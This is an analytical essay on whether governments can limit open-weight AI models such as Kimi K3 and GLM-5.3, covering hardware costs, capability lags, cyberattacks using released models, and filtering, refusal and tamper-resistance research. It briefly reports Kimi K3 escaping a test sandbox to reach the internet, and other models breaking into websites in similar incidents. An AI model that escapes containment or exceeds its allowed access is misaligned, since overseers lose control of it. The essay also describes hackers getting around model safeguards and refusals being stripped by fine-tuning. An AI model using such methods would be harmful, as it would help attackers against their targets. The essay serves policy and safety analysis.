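A business that serves K3 to many customers needs far more accelerators than the minimum, because they have to process many requests at once and exchange data quickly. Thunder Compute, which rents out accelerators, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for production use. Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

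A single server can probably hold K3, although Thunder Compute claims that none can. Dell lists the model as compatible with its XE9780 server and Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The server takes eight of these accelerators, with about 2 terabytes of memory in total. It is expensive, but a university or a medium-sized company could own one.

Governments can still regulate hardware. Accelerators are expensive, few companies make them, and most large clusters are in data centres that officials can find. A state could require its cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents dozens of accelerators at a time. But a company that rents out a bare machine doesn't normally see which model the customer loads onto it, and a customer who wants to avoid the check can rent in another country.

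### Can only a few actors run the largest models at a dangerous scale?

A senior machine-learning engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) thinks publishing weights changes little because the models need so much hardware to run. In a July 2026 interview, the engineer told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models at a scale that would threaten the country's national security, and that the one actor with enough, the United States, already has stronger models.

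Webster cites some support for the second point, an analysis by the American and British governments that rated leading Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber abilities. The US government would gain little from a copy of K3. But the price of rented computing shows that other actors can surely afford to run one too.

This estimate assumes that renting one 80-gigabyte accelerator costs $3 an hour, though real prices vary. Three servers with eight accelerators each have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough to hold K3's published files with some room to spare. They would cost $72 an hour, or about $3,500 for a weekend and $52,000 for a month. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would cost about $138,000 a month. Most governments could pay that out of a minor budget, and so could thousands of companies and the better-funded criminal groups.

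A patient user could run K3 without accelerators. For each new token, the computer has to read the model's 104 billion active parameters, which take up about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory that can read 400 gigabytes a second would produce at most seven or eight tokens a second, roughly as fast as a person reads. That is too slow to run hundreds of automated hacking agents, but it might be enough for one person who wants help with one attack.

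Many users don't need their own hardware because they can pay a hosting company by the token. The host can notice abuse and close the account, so a government has more control over hosted models than over private copies. How much control it has depends on whether the host monitors for abuse and which country the host is in.

Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run K3, though by less than it did for earlier models. Developers used to publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users could cut the memory needed to a quarter by compressing them to 4 bits. Moonshot already releases K3 at 4 bits. In August 2026 a third party released *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which stores most of the model at about 2.5 bits per parameter. By the simple calculation, this reduces the minimum from 18 accelerators to 11. Such heavy compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and 11 accelerators are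 still far more than most individuals can obtain.

The engineer's first point therefore depends on what counts as a threatening scale. Webster makes the best argument for that point. Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had found long-standing vulnerabilities in widely used software, but Webster notes that a team of security experts was also involved, using Anthropic's computing resources. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems may take thousands of attempts, far more than an attacker could make with only one slow copy of K3.

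Hackers can do plenty of harm without matching Anthropic's resources. According to CrowdStrike, some used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Those attacks may not threaten national security in the engineer's sense, but a government considering limits would be unlikely to ignore them. The engineer was also talking about threats to China. Threats to a smaller country with weaker defences might become dangerous much sooner.

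The barrier also falls over time. A B300 has more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator, so operators need fewer chips for the same file, even if each one costs more. Smaller models are improving as well, and DeepSeek has already replaced V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash. At 4 bits per parameter, V4.1-Flash would fit on four 80-gigabyte accelerators, which cost $12 an hour to rent at $3 each.

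The engineer is probably right that few groups can run thousands of copies of K3 today, but far more actors than just the United States can already run a single copy. Both numbers will grow even if Moonshot never publishes another model.

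## Do past releases defeat limits on later models?

Suppose a government decides that AI models above a certain level of ability are too dangerous to publish. If companies have already published models at that level, the decision may come too late. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. A limit can therefore only keep from people what the best released model (the most capable one with public weights) cannot already do.
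3. The best released model keeps improving for as long as releases continue.
4. So each month of delay raises the lowest level at which a limit can work.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If Beijing had banned the release of models that capable on 15 June, it could have kept that level of ability from the public, at least for a while. The same ban on 17 June would only have stopped other companies from publishing a substitute. Moonshot published Kimi K3 six weeks after GLM-5.2, which again raised the lowest capability level at which a ban on releases would be useful.

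The claim that released weights cannot be recalled holds up well, since copies would remain despite any order to delete them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights as irreversible.

Some limits, mainly those on release, only work above the level of the best model already released. A development limit can still prevent a better model even if dangerous ones are already public, and a use limit applies whichever model someone uses. The best model may also differ by ability. A model that writes excellent code may be mediocre at attacking networks, so past releases can defeat a limit on one ability and leave a limit on another intact.

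### How far behind is the best released model?

Researchers usually measure how many months the best open-weight model trails closed models. They take its score on a test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. This lag measures how long ago closed models reached 51, not how long open models will need to reach 60.

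Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

The four months and the 8 points don't quite fit together. By Epoch's estimates, the best models have gained 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so four months of progress should be worth about 5 points:

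14.5 points a year × 4/12 of a year ≈ 4.8 points

At that rate, 8 points would take more than six months. Closed models improve in jumps, which probably explains much of the difference. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to almost 8 points but didn't change how long after Gemini 3 Pro Kimi had reached its level.

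These scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing points between years is even riskier, because Epoch has evidently re-estimated its scores. It likened the 7-point gap of 2025 to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its May 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

A government that worries about cyberattacks should care more about cyber tests than about general scores. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and on simulated company networks, where the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models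 at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network results less weight because it had only a few networks to test on.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) rated its cyber ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

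It is unclear whether the cyber gap is still closing. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. In October Barry used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August. A lag of six or seven months puts it about level with the leading models of January or February, before the April jumps.

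Two general measurements are more recent than Epoch's. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimated that they are improving faster than closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months compared with 5.5. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 15 months, but that seems a lot to infer from a fitted curve. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

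| Measurement | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
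| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests but can't see the questions in private ones. *how far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them may use outside hosts that serve a degraded version of the open model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks open models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest (Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view because it sells closed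 models, but AISI's results support it, with a larger gap on whole attacks than on short tasks.

Past releases can't defeat a limit on an ability that only closed models have so far. Because open models lag behind closed ones, officials have perhaps four to seven months after a closed model shows a dangerous new ability to stop anyone from releasing an open model with the same ability. Chinese experts told Webster that they expect American developers to run into new dangers first, which may make officials in Beijing confident that they could block a release in time. They would still have to notice the danger, agree that it's serious and issue an order within a few months.

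By Epoch's scores, the best released model gained about 0.9 points a month between DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 (142.2) and Kimi K2.6 eleven months later (151.6). At that rate, a government that put off its decision for half a year would have had to set its limit about 5 points higher, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### What tests of Kimi K3 found

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The second, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can write working attack code for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' programs.

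| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | — | 1 | 6 and 7 (the best two) |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | — |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave the model full control | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

In the roughly six weeks between the releases of GLM-5.2 and K3, the best released model went from step 11 to step 17. That supports the claim that the lowest useful limit keeps moving up. But the last row shows that a limit could still have worked in July 2026. No public model was then known to write browser attacks that gave full control of a target, so a government could have banned the release of models with that ability. It was too late to keep people from getting a model that can sometimes break through a small, badly defended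 network, because K3 had done that once in ten attempts.

The evaluation is limited because its simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers put there for an attacker to find. AISI and CAISI also based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

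The comparison with closed models may overstate how far K3 is behind in practice. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, and ordinary customers can't do that. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so someone who downloads K3 gets roughly the model the institutes tested.

### What have attackers done with released models?

CrowdStrike attributes the attacks in 14 countries to a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda. In October 2026 the group attacked more than 200 organisations within 11 days, including foreign ministries and telecom companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model in the campaign, relying mainly on DeepSeek.

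CrowdStrike estimates that the hackers got into about 140 of these organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but it confirmed further activity by the intruders at only nine. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a person directed the attacks throughout and that CrowdStrike could not identify the other model. Vapor Panda has been hacking organisations since 2021, so it would surely have broken into some of these without AI.

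Even if DeepSeek helped the group a great deal, the group may not have needed public weights. It may have rented the model from a hosting company, much as it would rent a closed one. Public weights matter when attackers run their own copy or move to another host after losing an account.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, since other hackers have used closed models. CrowdStrike examined four groups that were active between May and August and found that they mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek's models. All four got around the models' safeguards, and one compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report.

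Some evidence suggests that AI has increased the number of attacks. State-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups may have had other reasons to attack more, so we can't attribute the whole increase to AI, let alone to open weights.

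In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that the attacks used flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Nobody was harmed, and the researchers were experts, but a small criminal group could afford the price.

Kimi K3 also caused alarm when the American security firm Frontier Security said on 6 August that the model had escaped a test environment developed by AISI and reached information outside it (Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*). *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that the model found loopholes that gave it access to the internet. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in similar incidents that summer, K3 did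 not try to break into anyone else's website.

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Frontier Security took K3's escape through a loophole to show that the model lacks sufficient cyber controls. The escape is evidence about the test environment as well as the model, and the article mentions similar breaches involving American models. The case provides little evidence about whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

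Attack software is as hard to recall as model weights. The developer of the program that Vapor Panda used withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate.

### Can a model become more capable after its release?

People can get more out of a model's weights after its release, so even a complete stop to new releases would not freeze what the public can do. The argument about the best released model rests on the mistaken assumption that the model's ability is fixed on the day of publication.

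Fine-tuning is one way past releases could defeat limits on later models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after it released GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the new model had the same base as the old one and that all the gains came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that already has its basic abilities. GLM-5.3 then came first among open models in Epoch's cyber ranking. Other people already had GLM-5.2's weights, so in principle they could have made similar improvements themselves, though they would have needed good data, skilled engineers and plenty of computing power. Z.ai's announcement is a company's account of its own work, but it is still a reason not to assume that a released model has reached its limit.

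People can also give a model better tools. A language model on its own only produces text, but software around it can let it run commands, keep notes and divide a job among several copies. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Vapor Panda's software did something similar with DeepSeek. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while this software could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA). Greater speed doesn't necessarily let an attacker succeed where a slower one would fail, but it does let one person attack many organisations at once.

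The third way is to use more computing power on each question, so that the model can reason for longer or try more approaches. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a cyber task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this limit was 3.1 hours. The researchers then reran the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the limit rose to 10.5 hours.

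The same study finds that this measure has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. We can use that to convert the gain into months of progress:

- 10.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 3.4, or about 1.8 doublings.
- 1.8 doublings × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months.

A larger budget was therefore worth about ten months of progress, longer than any lag in the table above. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers repeated only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. GPT-5.3 Codex is also closed, and open models may gain less. In AISI's network test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

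Open models do make attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, about 70 runs with V4-Pro would cost the same as one with Opus.

If a government sets a release limit by testing models with a small budget and basic tools, it will underestimate what people can do with those models a year later. It would have to leave a margin, and no one seems to know how large it should be.

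### New flagships still need large training runs

Fine-tuning and extra computing can improve an existing model, but the best reply to the argument is that a new generation usually requires a new training run on thousands of chips. A state can restrict such a run, and earlier releases don't make the chips easier to get.

The United States tried this in November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. The Vanguard USA (2026) describes a new Commerce Department rule against the practice. Anyone who exports the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a company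 can't get around it by spreading one cluster over several buildings.

A developer with 750 H100s could match the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs might achieve 40% of that.

- 750 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 19 million seconds, or a little over seven months.

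Less precise arithmetic could perhaps halve the time. A cluster just under the limit could therefore train a model like Kimi K2.5, but slowly. The same cluster would need about seven years to train GPT-5, which Epoch very tentatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule doesn't affect chips already in China, and the department can grant licences for larger clusters abroad.

The rule took effect on 19 November. A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was behind schedule. According to VOA, one of Reuters' sources thought the restrictions might delay the model until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to overseas computing.

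The rule should not be blamed for the whole delay. It was only a week old, so it can hardly have put Z.ai behind on a November model unless the company's suppliers had pulled back in advance. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will consider each request separately. Z.ai may also depend less on foreign computing than its competitors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, whereas Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. The forecast for Moonshot fits his account better than Z.ai's delay does, but it comes from an anonymous source and assumes a complete loss of access.

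American companies' efforts to stop distillation may also cause delays. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects efforts to stop distillation to hurt some developers sooner than the computing rule does, because they use other models' outputs in post-training to produce updates between flagships. He thinks the rule will matter more for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

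If the restrictions do slow the flagships, the best released model will also improve more slowly. Suppose that model is four months behind when it is released, and no developer publishes a better one for a year. Just before the next release, it would be 16 months behind, and a government could still limit many abilities that would have become public at the current pace. But if one developer, such as DeepSeek, kept to its old schedule, most of that extra time would disappear, because the argument depends only on the best model anyone has released.

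Analysts disagree about how long foreign pressure can have this effect. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. He says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable later. If a developer trained its models entirely on Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, Washington could no longer slow it by restricting rented computing, though Beijing still could.

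## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of weights before release?

A government that cannot recall published weights could still try to regulate what developers put into them. If a model could write good software and explain chemistry without helping anyone attack a network or make a weapon, publishing it would do much less harm. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter dangerous material out of its training data, or train the weights so that later changes do not easily restore a missing ability. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on small models and on biology or medicine. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot and Tencent said they had filtered the training data of their flagship models to limit hacking ability, the area where the evidence for filtering is weakest.

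### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually teach refusals late in training, when the model already has most of its knowledge. This late training changes which questions the model answers more than what it knows. On a hosted service, the provider can back up the refusals with software that checks each request and reply. Someone with a private copy can switch that software off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems.

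People with the weights can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, and they have already made thousands of text models with disabled safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against prompts designed to get around its refusals, but cautioned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, weakened the refusals of the released GLM-5.3 and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

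Some developers add defences meant to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely failed.

Refusals still have some value because many people use a model as released or through a hosting company, so a state could reasonably require them. But they would do little to stop a capable hacking group, which has the motive and skill to remove them.

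### Filtering the training data

If a model has never seen material on a subject, fine-tuning has to teach it the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others.

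The filter first searched every document for words on a blocklist. The strictest version removed any document with at least two of these words, which cut 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

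The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers used 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone, plus a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

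The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

However, when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as a normal model would be expected to. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this unless someone had tampered with the model. None of the defences, alone or combined, worked when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

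Someone who can find the right paper to put in a prompt could also read it without the model, so this failure may matter less than it appears. The low cost of fine-tuning is a more serious problem. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data will be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and writing a set of genuinely dangerous instructions would need rarer expertise. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering works best against people who know little about the subject, and much less well against a state weapons programme with its own experts and documents.

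A filter that removes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text to eliminate a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because models this small are too weak for tests of truly dangerous abilities. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse in other subjects.

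Filtering worked better as the models grew, but even the largest had less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters. Results from bigger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers rarely say how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell why filtering works in some cases and not others.

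Filtering seems to suppress knowledge of a whole scientific field fairly well, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost any document.

A developer could also confine a dangerous ability to a small group of parameters during training, then delete those parameters before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, which produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. A government might like that arrangement because it would keep the full ability within the country.

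A government that chose the filters could also use them for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques can help censors, warns that the same methods can remove historical events or viewpoints from a model. If Beijing prescribed what developers must leave out, foreign users would have reason to ask whether such material was missing too.

### Making the weights resist modification

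Researchers have spent years developing methods, usually called unlearning, that are meant to remove an ability from a finished model. The developers often report that their methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods hold for only several hundred steps when other teams test them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

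In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the removal into pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights in the opposite direction from usual, making the model worse at predicting them. They trained models of four sizes, the largest with about a billion parameters.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on everything. For the largest size, the results were:

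| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little effect on general performance. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of what the model read in pretraining. After longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model was also no better protected than the token-filtered one when tested on answering medical questions rather than predicting medical text.

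Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning here but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different models and subjects, and they measured different skills. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles, the test used here, by picking up their style and vocabulary, but that wouldn't help it much with the biology exam questions in *Deep Ignorance*. A regulator who wrote "must resist fine-tuning" into a rule would have to specify which test counts.

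Developers might be able to manipulate even a carefully specified test. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that removing every trace of the forbidden data does not determine how quickly a model will learn the subject later, because the speed also depends on how the weights are arranged. A developer can slow fine-tuning by rescaling some of the weights, without removing any more data or changing any of the model's answers. A model could therefore look resistant in one standard test while retaining just as much of the forbidden information, and an attacker who used a different training method might not be slowed.

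### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Most people who want help with programming never ask about dangerous viruses, so a developer can leave much of virology out of the training data without losing many customers. Hacking is much closer to the work these models are sold for. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, and descriptions of such flaws appear in bug reports, code comments, textbooks and the notes that accompany software updates. Filtering them all out would make the model worse at programming.

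Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, naming offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined abilities. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation for their success with biology also suggests that filtering will work less well for hacking. Some hacking ability is precise knowledge, such as how a particular attack tool works, but much of it is skill at reading unfamiliar code and working out what it does, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

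An attacker can also supply much of the missing knowledge. Software companies publish details of flaws when they fix them, and a model can read those details in a prompt, just as the filtered biology models read abstracts. According to Kumari, Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about known browser flaws, and the model used it to build a working attack. The test shows how much a model that programs well can do with public information, but not how a filtered model would do, since no one has reported that this one was filtered for cyber content.

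Filtering pretraining text would miss dangerous abilities that current models learn through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to more of this training and to artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai said the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected as this training expanded. But Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

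A state could tell developers to leave out such exercises, but a skilled team with enough computing power could still add them to a published model.

### What Chinese developers did in 2026

A year earlier, Chinese developers had published very little about any of this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences on removing unsafe data, while the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in the survey. Western developers did only somewhat better, and none of the ten reported training a model to resist tampering. The companies may have used methods they did not report.

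Moonshot has given the most information about its filtering. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks had got into both the text used in the middle stage of training and the practice environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed them from both and kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

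The filtered model failed 19% of the test, twice the other version's 9.5%, but still kept about nine-tenths of that version's score. It also did better than its predecessor, K3, so Moonshot at most slowed the growth of public hacking ability. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and they don't show how much fine-tuning would close the gap.

Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release the best open hacking model in the world and still meet this aim, as long as some American model was better. A government that wanted to limit what the public can download would need a stricter standard, based on the best open model already released.

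Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4. According to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company said it had filtered out material on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing, and kept only "defensive" cybersecurity content. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so this filter also removes material that defenders use. Tencent doesn't seem to have published a comparison like Moonshot's.

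Willison (2026) recorded on 29 August that Tencent had published the weights of a preview of Hy4, with the same 770 billion parameters as the final model. It is unclear whether Tencent had filtered the preview's training data. If it hadn't, anyone who wants the abilities that Tencent removed in November can start from the preview.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests and hardening. It gave selected security partners special access. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Z.ai did not claim to have removed the model's cyber ability, and the later Anthropic tests suggest that after the hardening the model could still hack and its refusals could still be removed.

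| Model | What the developer says it did | The developer's evidence | Outside test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber data and practice tasks | 81.0%, compared with 90.5% unfiltered | None known |
| Hy4 | Removed offensive cyber material | None known | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights, tested the model and warned affected projects | A public register of flaws | Anthropic could weaken its refusals |

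Ding and Anderson say the reduced abilities followed the commerce ministry's October proposal to ban exports of AI attack tools. That may be true of Tencent, but the proposal was only a week old when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have started removing data earlier, because the filtering was part of the model's training. It may have known what the ministry was planning or reacted to the criticism of K3 in July.

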